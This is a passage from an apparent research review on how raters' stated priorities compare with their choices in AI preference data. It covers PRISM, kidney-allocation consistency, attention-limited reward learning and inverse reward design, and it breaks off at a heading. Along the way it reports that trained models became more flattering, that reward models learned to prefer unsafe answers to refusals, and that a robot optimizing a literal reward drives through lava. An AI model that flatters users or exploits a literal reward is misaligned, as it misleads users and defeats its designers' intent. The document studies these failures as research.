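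Chen and colleagues therefore tried two other measures of each quality. One combined all twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted what participants said about their favourite answers. The other used the reputation of the AI model that wrote the answer, not the text itself. If one half of the participants had described a model's answers as especially safe, the researchers gave every answer from that model a high safety score when they analysed the other half.

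| Measure of each quality | Average γ, each measure tested separately | Average γ, all three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Best combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinion of the AI model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who gave safety a high priority favoured models that others considered safe. Pairing each priority with the models' reputation for a different quality gave an average γ of −0.06, so the match was specific to the quality. However, participants who thought a model was good at one thing usually thought it was good at everything. Removing this general reputation reduced the average γ for matching qualities from 0.93 to 0.29, still clearly above zero.

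Even 0.93 is a modest effect. If one person's relative priority for safety is a standard deviation higher than another's, she gives a model's reputation for safety about one rating point more weight, which is a sixth of the weight people in general gave to length.

### What people said about length

PRISM participants also wrote a comment on each conversation, and some of them brought up length themselves. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect such comments and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer or more detailed ones.

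People's requests for shorter answers matched how they scored. The expected weight on length was 6.16 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations than for someone who never did, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. The difference was still 3.50 points when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. People's stated relative priorities for the seven qualities did not predict their weight on length.

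A check by an independent coder suggested that about a quarter of the requests the rules detected were mistakes, and that the rules missed around four fifths of the real ones. A request for shorter answers also did not predict the weight on length in the same conversation, even though we might expect the closest match there.

Comments are also not necessarily better than importance ratings in general. Participants could comment on length but had no slider for it. A direct question about length before the first conversation might have worked just as well, and Chen and colleagues suggest testing such questions.

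Participants who said they had chosen an answer for its factuality also tended to rate that answer as factual (an association of 0.55), but the matching text features had almost no relation to their reasons (0.03). If the pharmacist says she picked answer A because it was more accurate, she probably does think A is accurate, but her reason doesn't show whether the doses, the length or the confident tone gave her that impression. She would also have given her reason and her rating at the same time, after choosing, so she could have made one fit the other.

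### Predicting new choices

Knowing someone's priorities is useful to a developer if it helps predict what she will choose. Chen and colleagues built a shared model from other people's scores, and it correctly predicted which of two answers a new person would score higher for 65.8% of pairs. They then added various kinds of information about the person.

| Change to the shared model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
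|---|---|
| Adding her comments on length and formatting | +0.13 |
| Adding her liking for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Adding her priorities, matched to the models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Adding feature weights from her own scores | −0.02 |
| Adding her priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Adding her demographic details and experience of AI | −0.55 |
| Replacing it with a more flexible shared model | +1.11 |

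The best personal information improved the prediction for a net 13 pairs out of 10,000. A more flexible statistical method that used no information about the individual improved it for 111. Eldagla and colleagues found a similar result in another dataset.

People do differ, though. If their weights on length follow a bell curve, the estimated spread implies that about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. But six conversations are too few to identify them. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.02. The correlation was barely higher for simulated people with stable preferences, at 0.04 for length.

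These results are less informative about how many judgements a developer could save. The shared model had already learned from more than a thousand people, so the test shows only that importance ratings add little to a large collection of scores. It doesn't show how useful they would be to a developer with no scores yet, who should benefit most from stated weights according to the theory. The researchers also didn't test whether the average person's stated weights would make a good starting point for everyone.

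### Poor self-knowledge or poor measures

The results only partly fit the simplest explanation for the weak match, which is that people don't know how they judge answers. If people had no idea of their criteria, neither a better measure of safety or factuality nor their comments about length would have revealed a match.

Poor measurement explains more of the pattern. The text features were crude, and the match improved when the researchers instead used the models' reputations, which are based on people's impressions. But each reputation is an average over many people, which reduces random error and makes any real relationship easier to detect. The reputations also come only from answers that somebody had liked best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects from a real difference between impressions and text.

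The weight people give to each criterion may also change with the request. Someone can sincerely say that caution matters and still dislike warnings in an answer about pasta. The weight a person gave to length varied as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people, and a single importance rating can't describe that variation.

Short histories can't explain why the average γ was so low. They make each person's revealed weights very uncertain, as in Farber's study of food choices, but Chen and colleagues estimated γ from everyone's scores together. Noise in the scores only widens the margin of error on that estimate, while errors in the text features and in the importance ratings pull the estimate towards zero.

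The study is a working paper, and its data and code are so far available only on request. The researchers wrote down their main tests in advance but did not register them publicly, and they added the three-way comparison of measures later. The models date from 2023, and 13% of their answers stopped mid-sentence. Some of the weight on length may therefore reflect raters' dislike of unfinished answers, which the fluency measure did not capture.

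The most useful next step would be an experiment in which researchers write pairs of answers that differ in one known way, such as the number of factual errors, and ask people beforehand how much that difference matters to them. A weak match between stated priorities and ratings would then be much harder to attribute to flawed measures.

### The same people two years later

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back in September 2025, and 530 took part. In 2023, each had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. When shown their own text again, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made changes, most of them small. This stability is not evidence that participants know their own criteria, because a systematic misreport would be just as stable and people easily agree with their own sensible statements.

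The main experiment tested what a developer gains from this kind of data. Participants wrote a prompt and chose the best of four answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All the models used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small language model, except for some of the prompted versions.

| Version of the model | What it had learned about the participant | How often participants chose it |
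|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings, with a personal code | The participant's own 2023 ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | Nothing specific | 28.5% |
| Original model | Nothing | 22.0% |
| Model with a description in its prompt | Written facts about the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. After longer conversations, participants rated the personal version only 1.5 points higher than the shared one on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, training on a person's own ratings added little to training on the whole group's, both when researchers predicted scores and when they asked people to talk to the trained model.

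Answers scored lower on average when the prompt included a description of the participant, mostly because some descriptions contained only demographic facts, such as age and employment. Answers based on those averaged 52 points. When the description also summarised the participant's written preferences and past ratings, answers averaged 59, about the same as the original model's. The result is therefore only limited evidence against describing people to a model in words, and larger models might use such descriptions better.

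Longer answers did better here too, with every extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplying its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Answers from the two trained versions were about 49 characters longer than the original's, which at this rate would raise their odds by 25%. The odds for the version trained on everyone's ratings were 31% higher than the original's, so length alone could account for most of that advantage. The personal version still had a significant advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

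Training had therefore strengthened a preference that the importance questions never covered. It also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated answers with these traits higher, even among answers of the same length. Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits in a short test but would be worse off with them over months of use.

### Sixty readers of fiction

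Six conversations per person may be too few to show how useful individual data can be. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected much more from each of 60 readers. Each reader chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, amateur stories and texts by language models. Readers also answered 34 survey questions about their reading, and rated how important they found qualities such as a gripping plot, rich characters and skilful language.

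A small language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the others with 75.8% accuracy, and with about 70% accuracy when trained on only 15. Personal data gave far better results here than in PRISM, probably because tastes in fiction vary more and each reader made many more choices. When Chung and colleagues instead predicted the majority's choice, accuracy was 67.7%, no better than a language model that had seen none of the data. Predicting the majority's choice is a different task from predicting one reader's, so the difference between 75.8% and 67.7% isn't the gain from personalisation.

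The survey answers contained some information about readers' choices, but a model that used those answers and everyone's choices did not reliably beat one trained on a single reader's choices alone. Asking readers about their taste therefore seems to add little once a developer has their choices.

As in PRISM, the questions and the choices didn't cover quite the same things. A reader who wants a gripping plot and rich characters can hardly find either in a 150-word fragment, and Chung and colleagues deliberately limited their study to style and subject matter. A reader could therefore know what she likes in a novel and still give answers that don't predict her choices between fragments.

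The survey was also much quicker. Fifteen pairs contain about 4,500 words, which take nearly 20 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, while most of the survey questions only required ticking a box. For passages of this length, a developer might learn more in the same few minutes by asking about style.

### Features that nobody thought to ask about

Developers can only ask about features they have thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find the others. A program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A neural network called a sparse autoencoder describes this difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where it is strong. A logistic regression then estimates how much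 each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about people's choices. In PRISM, participants were 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic, and 8 points less likely to choose one that asserted a definite opinion. They preferred a neutral tone. A developer would struggle to learn this from a slider about "diversity of viewpoints" or from a count of phrases such as "some people argue".

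Some features show how a revealed weight can mislead. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Eldagla and colleagues used, raters were 34 points less likely to choose an answer that stressed sustainability. Three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it had nothing to do with the question. A rater who said she cared about the environment would seem to contradict herself by rejecting these answers, but she could care about it and still find it irrelevant to the question.

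Movva and colleagues also compared the features with people's written explanations. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation mentioned at least one of the roughly four features on which the answers differed. Features that didn't apply to the pair still matched the explanation 33% of the time, so the test was fairly lenient. People can evidently describe real differences between two answers, but the test doesn't show that the difference they mention decided their choice.

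People in Community Alignment disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight on this feature from 16 conversations improved predictions by about one point on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking. Asking each person a single question might give the same information, since people can easily see whether a text has bullet points, but Movva and colleagues didn't test this.

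### Votes against refusals

*What's in My Human Feedback?* reports that a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. This was the largest effect in the paper with serious consequences for safety. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one model had usually been right to refuse a harmful request, and that the voter had chosen the other model's unsafe answer.

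They then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a new reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, random guessing would get 25% right. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. After this small correction, the new model got 46.2%, which still meant it was wrong more than half the time. It showed no measurable loss in other areas such as mathematics.

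LMArena's voters may have known what they wanted. Someone who asks a chatbot for explicit or illegal content and votes for the model that provides it isn't misreporting their preference. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from an AI developer's paid raters, people preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. PRISM participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but LMArena doesn't collect importance ratings, so we can't tell whether its voters would also have called safety important.

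## Studies of raters who judge the same thing twice

Researchers who compare stated weights with choices usually see each choice only once. If the two don't match, the rater may have misreported her criteria, or she may have chosen differently than she would have the next day. Researchers can find out which by asking the same question again. People who choose between hypothetical kidney patients depart from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. How a developer should handle this inconsistency depends on its cause.

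### Kidney decisions over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions, about two days apart, and made 60 comparisons in each. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished the study judged each pair ten times. The program shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions each time to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

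The repeated pairs differed in difficulty. In one of the two easy pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the second did better on all seven other features. In the two pairs with the most trade-offs, four features favoured one patient and four favoured the other.

The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They were probably more careful than typical raters.

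Keswani and colleagues measured how often people departed from the answer they usually gave to a pair. The average was between 6% and 20%, and was lowest for the easy pairs. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will contradict herself 32% of the time when she judges the pair twice. A person who guessed would depart from her most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten tries, so the highest averages are roughly halfway between perfect consistency and guessing.

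The easiest pair also gives a rough upper limit on careless slips, because people had little other reason to change their answer. If 6% of all answers were slips, each comparison near a tie would provide 77% as much information as it would without slips. Christiano and colleagues' assumption of a 5% flip rate therefore looks reasonable for careful raters.

People also changed their answers more if they seemed to use many features, took longer to decide, or found a pair difficult. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model treats choices as random and still predicts more changes on close pairs. The study's measure of difficulty is also partly circular. It uses each person's fitted weights to calculate how close a pair is, and inconsistent people have smaller fitted weights, which make every pair look close.

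### Whether people changed their minds

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement between the predictions was lower when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

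Much of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed. With 60 answers, each estimated weight has an error of at least 0.26 in the units used earlier, where a weight of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73% for a typical difference. If someone has eight fixed weights and picks the patient she rates higher 78% of the time, two models, each fitted to 60 of her answers, would disagree on at least roughly 15% of new pairs. But this error doesn't depend on the time between sessions, so the lower agreement over longer gaps is some evidence of real change.

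The researchers then split the 404 participants at the median on both measures. Both answers and models were stable for 147 of them and unstable for 153. A neural network trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers.

Some of these extra errors are unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a model with exactly her weights will still mispredict 20% of her answers. So the higher error rate doesn't mean the models learned the wrong weights.

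Errors that grow over time are better evidence, since random mistakes would keep the error rate constant. For three of the four sessions used as training data, errors in the unstable group grew significantly after training. The growth was slow. For models trained on the first session, the error rate rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of comparisons since training doubled.

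People who gave stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers would be the better guide. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

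The least stable participants seemed to use the most features and to change their weights a lot. Both findings may partly result from how they were measured. Errors in the fitted weights can make an ignored feature look slightly important, so participants who answer noisily appear to use many features. The measure of change adds up the differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise.

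### Few features used, many named

After the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, from −3 (strongly against giving a patient the kidney) to 3 (strongly in favour). They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with the importance of each feature in the fitted models. The gap between scores and fitted importance was largest in the group with the most stable answers (p = 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or descriptions matched the models.

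We might expect the opposite, because inconsistent choices usually make people look less self-aware. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the stable participants based their choices on very few features but still rated several others as relevant. Slovic and Lichtenstein described the same habit in 1971.

The scale itself may encourage it. Ignoring the sign, raters give any feature that matters a score from 1 to 3, so they can't score one such feature more than three times as high as another. Suppose years of life gained accounts for 80% of a rater's decisions and each of the other seven features for about 3%. If she scores it 3 and the others 1, her scores imply 30% and 10% each. She would still rank years of life first, which may be why the groups' ranks showed no such difference.

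People may also name a feature because they remember using it to break a tie. Such ties are rare among random pairs, so the feature would hardly affect the fitted weights. Others may have started with many features, dropped most of them, and included the dropped ones when they reported their strategy for the whole study.

Unstable participants could also have looked more self-aware than they were, because noise spreads their fitted importance over many features, which resembles a list of fairly even scores. The larger gap among consistent people is therefore weak evidence that they know their own criteria less well. Asking people to divide 100 points among the features would at least let them express a ratio greater than three.

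### Four reasons for a changed answer

If the pharmacist picks answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, a developer could explain the change in several ways.

| Explanation | How her answers would vary | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Around the same split in every session | Average over many answers |
| Limited attention | Close to an even split, even though one answer is much better | Help her see the difference |
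| Change of mind | One answer wins early and the other later | Find out which view she stands by |
| No settled preference | With the wording, the order or whatever she has just read | Improve the question, or leave the answer out |

The wrong remedy for inconsistent answers can make the reward model worse. Some training methods give recent choices more weight, which makes sense if a rater has changed her mind. If her answers only vary at random, these methods discount good data from her earlier choices. Averaging all her choices suits random variation, but after a real change of mind it can produce criterion weights she never held.

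Repeated pairs can help to separate random error from a change of mind. Random error should change as many answers within a 20-minute session as between sessions, whereas few people would change their minds within 20 minutes. The kidney study repeated pairs both within and between sessions, but its measure of stability combines the two.

### Differences that raters overlook

Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that an even split of votes can have two causes. The items may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters rarely notice, such as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle error. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in score.

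Xing adds two terms to the model:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (true score of A − true score of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. The true scores are those the rater would give after considering everything relevant. β measures how much attention the rater gives to the difference between these scores, and η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as position on the screen. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, attention only changes the scale of the scores, but if β differs between pairs, it can distort them.

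In Xing's example, three items have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the effect sizes for which he reports that the result holds.

| Pair | True difference | β | How often the better item wins | Bradley–Terry prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| Best and worst | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| Middle and worst | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

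The better item wins a majority in every pair, yet the fitted model ranks the middle item first. The middle item scores highest because it beats the worst item by a wide margin, while the best item beats the other two only narrowly. This could happen if the middle and worst answers have the same layout, so that the error in one stands out, and the best answer is organised differently and is harder to compare with either.

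More votes give a more precise estimate of β multiplied by the difference in true scores, but they can't separate the two. Xing proves that the same vote shares are compatible with many different sets of true scores. Even if a developer knew β and only wanted to find out which item was better, the number of votes needed would grow with 1/β² when β is small. Halving the attention a difference receives would therefore quadruple the number of votes needed.

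To test the theory, Xing looked for results that no single set of scores can explain. If one chatbot beats a second by one unit of log-odds, and the second beats a third by one unit, the first should beat the third by two. He tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Such inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where one set of scores determined the votes (p = 0.008).

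The departure from a single score is real but small, and it became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing also acknowledges that there may be a simpler explanation. The votes come from many people and prompts, and one chatbot may be better at code while another is better at poetry.

His other evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer to all 31,854 comparisons. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, so response times could help show it.

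It is less certain whether they would reveal an overlooked error in a chatbot's answer, because a rater who doesn't notice the error may choose quickly and confidently. The bars experiment didn't test this case, since everything relevant was on the screen.

If the pharmacist overlooks a dangerous interaction in answer B, asking her to judge only the answers' accuracy might draw her attention to it. Asking how important accuracy is would not, because she may value accuracy highly and still miss the mistake.

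### Raters with no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some answers in feedback data don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions twice, months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

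In other cases, people build a preference while they answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that someone may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher numerical rating. People also make different choices about a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than 10% mortality. These answers are some evidence of what people care about, but only under the conditions in which they gave them.

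Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person had scored nearly identical prompts and answers. In 20% of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and AI model were exactly the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these and had constructed one on the spot in 14. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

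These proportions don't show how common missing preferences are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also classified the cases largely by content, assuming that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. The scores may instead have changed because PRISM participants usually scored several answers to a prompt together, so the same greeting could have been the best of the set on one occasion and the worst on another.

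The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent apart from wording. Ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. With only three pairs, the percentage depends heavily on whether raters also saw the prompts in each pair as equivalent.

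The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency therefore doesn't always average out, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a standard noise model would not capture this pattern.

However, some of this inconsistency may come from the scale. A person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily give the same item two ratings 15 points apart. Removing the second person might exclude a more lenient view of harm without making the data more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model.

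Inconsistencies in these studies also persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them. Neither demographic nor psychological measures predicted who would be inconsistent. A developer therefore can't easily screen for consistent raters in advance, just as Morris and colleagues could not identify people with good self-knowledge.

If many raters have no settled preference, stated weights have a similar problem. Someone can sincerely rate "safety" at 80 without having decided how much safety she would give up for a more useful answer. The developer would get a number whether or not she had decided, so both importance questions and comparisons should let raters say they have no view.

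### Attempts to make raters more consistent

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, randomly divided 200 pairs of texts by language models into two groups. Three raters gave only an overall preference for each pair in the first group. For the second group, they scored how well each text followed the request, then its expression, readability, richness of content and logic, before giving an overall preference. The raters agreed with one another more on the individual qualities than on the direct overall preferences, and their overall preferences also agreed more when they had scored the qualities first.

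Quan, though, measured agreement between raters, not how consistent each rater was. The form may have increased agreement by giving all three people the same list of criteria. If one of them would normally care about humour, which is not on the list, her answers would become more like the others' but less like her own preferences. Basu and colleagues' driving experiment is more direct evidence about consistency. People chose more consistently when they also answered feature questions, but the pairs they saw were easier.

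Developers can also change how raters approach the comparison. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied a mismatch between how people judge and how the learning program models their judgements. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game and then compared short clips of a vehicle's route. The program may model people as preferring the clip that earns more points, while people may prefer the clip with better decisions, such as heading for a distant goal rather than making a detour for a coin.

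The researchers tried to shift people towards one of two ways of judging, then measured how well the formula for that way predicted their choices.

| Change | People in each group | Towards counting points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
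| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | Not significant |

The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes when they wanted people to judge points, and which reflected better decision-making when they wanted people to judge decisions. In a version of the game that involved chance, another wording shifted people significantly towards judging decisions, although the researchers had written it to encourage a different way of judging. Developers therefore need to test a new question before they rely on it.

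The rewards learned after these changes usually led to better play in the game. One exception was the group that had trained to count points and then judged clips from the same game. Its answers produced worse results than the control group's. Most of the groups were very small, and the experimenters had taught everyone how many points each outcome was worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test whether people gave the same answer twice.

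Their results still matter for repeated questions, because repetition can't correct this kind of mismatch. The pharmacist might choose the answer a cautious professional should give, while the developer assumes she is choosing the one a patient would find most useful. Her answers could then be perfectly consistent, and each new comparison would make the developer more confident in the wrong reward.

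### Asking for weights twice

Repeating comparisons averages out random error if the rater sees the relevant differences and the developer interprets her choices correctly. A developer who wants to learn weights can usually get as much information from new pairs, so he needs to repeat only a sample to measure consistency. If a rater changes her answer on 20% of repeated pairs, 100 repeats would measure that rate to within about eight percentage points.

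Whether people would report the same weights twice needs a separate test, because Keswani and colleagues asked for scores and ranks only once. Most of the returning PRISM participants stood by the preferences they had written two years earlier, but they had the old text in front of them. A stricter test would be to ask for the weights again without showing the earlier ones. The gap would have to be long enough for people to forget their first answers, since four importance ratings are much easier to remember than 60 comparisons.

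The difference between two reports shows how large the random error is. If each report has an independent error with variance τ², their difference has variance 2τ². A typical difference of 0.28 would so imply a τ of 0.2, the value at which ten reports matched at least 100 comparisons in the earlier example.

When the developer subtracts one report from the other, an error that is the same in both cancels out. If the pharmacist says both times that brevity doesn't matter, when in fact it affects her choices, the difference is zero and the developer would take her least accurate answer to be her most reliable. Her choices can reveal the mistake, because over enough varied pairs she will pick shorter answers more often than her stated weights predict.

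## Combining stated weights with choices, and the cost of a wrong weight

A developer who has both a rater's stated weights and some of her choices can use the weights as a first estimate and the choices to correct it. This works well only if the developer knows roughly how accurate the stated weights are. The damage from any remaining error depends on what the AI system can trade away during training.

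### A stated weight as a first estimate

Suppose the pharmacist's report of a weight is right on average, with an error variance of τ². The inverse of a variance is called the precision, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. Her report contributes 1/τ². By the Cramér–Rao bound, n comparisons contribute at most n/4 for each weight, so

precision of the merged weight ≤ 1/τ² + n/4

A report with a τ of 0.5 contributes 4, which is worth at least 16 comparisons. The merged weight is an average in which each source counts in proportion to its precision:

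merged weight = (stated weight × 1/τ² + revealed weight × n/4) / (1/τ² + n/4)

In the units of this formula, where typical pairs differ by one unit on each feature, the pharmacist's true weight on brevity is 0.4, but she says it is zero. If her choices reflect her true weight and are as informative as possible, the merged weight moves towards 0.4, but more slowly the more the developer trusts her report.

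| Comparisons | Merged weight if the developer assumes τ = 0.5 | Merged weight if the developer assumes τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Most comparisons provide less than the maximum information, so in practice a developer would fit the weights to the choices instead of using n/4. The fit would use the usual Bradley–Terry penalty plus, for each feature, the squared difference between the fitted and stated weights, divided by 2τ².

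### How far to trust each rater

A developer can estimate τ by comparing a rater's stated weights with her revealed ones. Both contain errors, so he has to subtract the part that comes from the choices:

τ² ≈ average squared gap between stated and revealed weights − error variance of the revealed weights

With ten features and 100 comparisons, each revealed weight has an error variance of at least 0.04. If the average squared gap is 0.29, subtracting that error leaves a τ² of about 0.25, so τ is about 0.5. But because there are only ten gaps, the average of their squares could easily be off by 45%, and τ might be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.62. With only twenty comparisons, the range would be about 0.2 to 0.7, which is still narrow enough to spot a rater whose reports are nearly useless. For other raters, the developer could start from the average τ of earlier raters and adjust it as choices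 come in.

This estimate includes steady errors, which the developer would miss if he only asked for the weights twice. Suppose the pharmacist's repeated reports imply a τ of 0.2, but the gaps between her reports and her choices imply 0.5. The difference in variance is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so her reports probably contain steady errors of around 0.46 per weight.

### Errors that repeat

The merging formula assumes that the reports' errors are independent. If the pharmacist says ten times that brevity doesn't matter, and the developer assumes a τ of 0.2 for each report, the reports have a combined precision of 250. It would then take at least 1,000 comparisons to move the merged weight even halfway to the true one.

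The remedy is to give the steady error a variance of its own, σ². The precision of m reports is then

1 / (σ² + τ²/m)

With a σ of 0.4 and a τ of 0.2, this gives the same ceiling of 25 comparisons as before, however often she repeats her report. Her choices can therefore correct the mistake fairly quickly. The same applies to reports from many people. If most raters understate how much the same feature matters to them, averaging a thousand reports makes the developer confident in the wrong weight.

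A developer can undo some steady errors that follow a simple pattern. If a rater's stated weights always lie halfway between an equal split and her true weights, the developer can double each weight's distance from the equal split. He needs her choices only to learn that the factor is two. A forgotten feature is harder to correct, because this scaling won't restore its true weight. The developer could ask a small group of raters for both stated weights and many comparisons, measure how much they understate each feature, and correct everyone's stated weights by that amount. This helps only if the other raters make the same mistake.

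### The cases a rater had in mind

A stated weight may also be accurate for the answers the rater was thinking of and wrong for others. To allow for this, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its writer wants, and interpreting it based on the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward contains no penalty for lava. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

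Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly wants in the setting she expects:

chance of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that setting)

β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the true one. No map Alice considered had any lava, so every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her reward is therefore evidence about dirt and grass, but the robot learns nothing from it about lava. It then draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route that does best under the worst of them, which keeps it off the lava.

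The full calculation has to cover every other reward Alice might have written and what the robot would have done with each, so it is rarely feasible. One shortcut is to work out how the robot would behave under her reward in the expected setting, then treat that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise each type of terrain. The method still helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All methods did worse when the robot first sorted the terrain into the known types, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

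They also simulated two sensors that agreed during training and disagreed on new terrain. The written reward used one sensor, but the other would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. A chat assistant could face the same problem with length and accuracy. If longer answers were always more accurate in the rater's examples, we can't tell from her weights which of the two she wanted.

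Suppose the pharmacist said brevity doesn't matter after reading twenty answers of about the same length. Her stated weight of zero is then weak evidence of how she would judge answers three times as long, so the developer should assign it a large τ. If the twenty answers varied a lot in accuracy, her stated weight for accuracy may deserve a small τ. To interpret stated weights this way, a developer has to record which answers the rater saw.

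The analogy is imperfect because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer chose her reward for the behaviour it produces, whereas a rater who fills in importance ratings has usually not seen what an assistant trained on them would do. They also assume independent errors and leave systematic ones to future work. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and they expect it would be better for the robot to ask the designer about the unfamiliar terrain.

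In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. The pharmacist could state her weights once for questions about doses and again for questions about side effects. But if she forgets to include brevity both times, the program would count the same mistake as two pieces of evidence.

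Her true criteria may also include something the questionnaire left out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this by letting the true reward come from a different set than the rewards a designer can write.

### One formula for every kind of feedback

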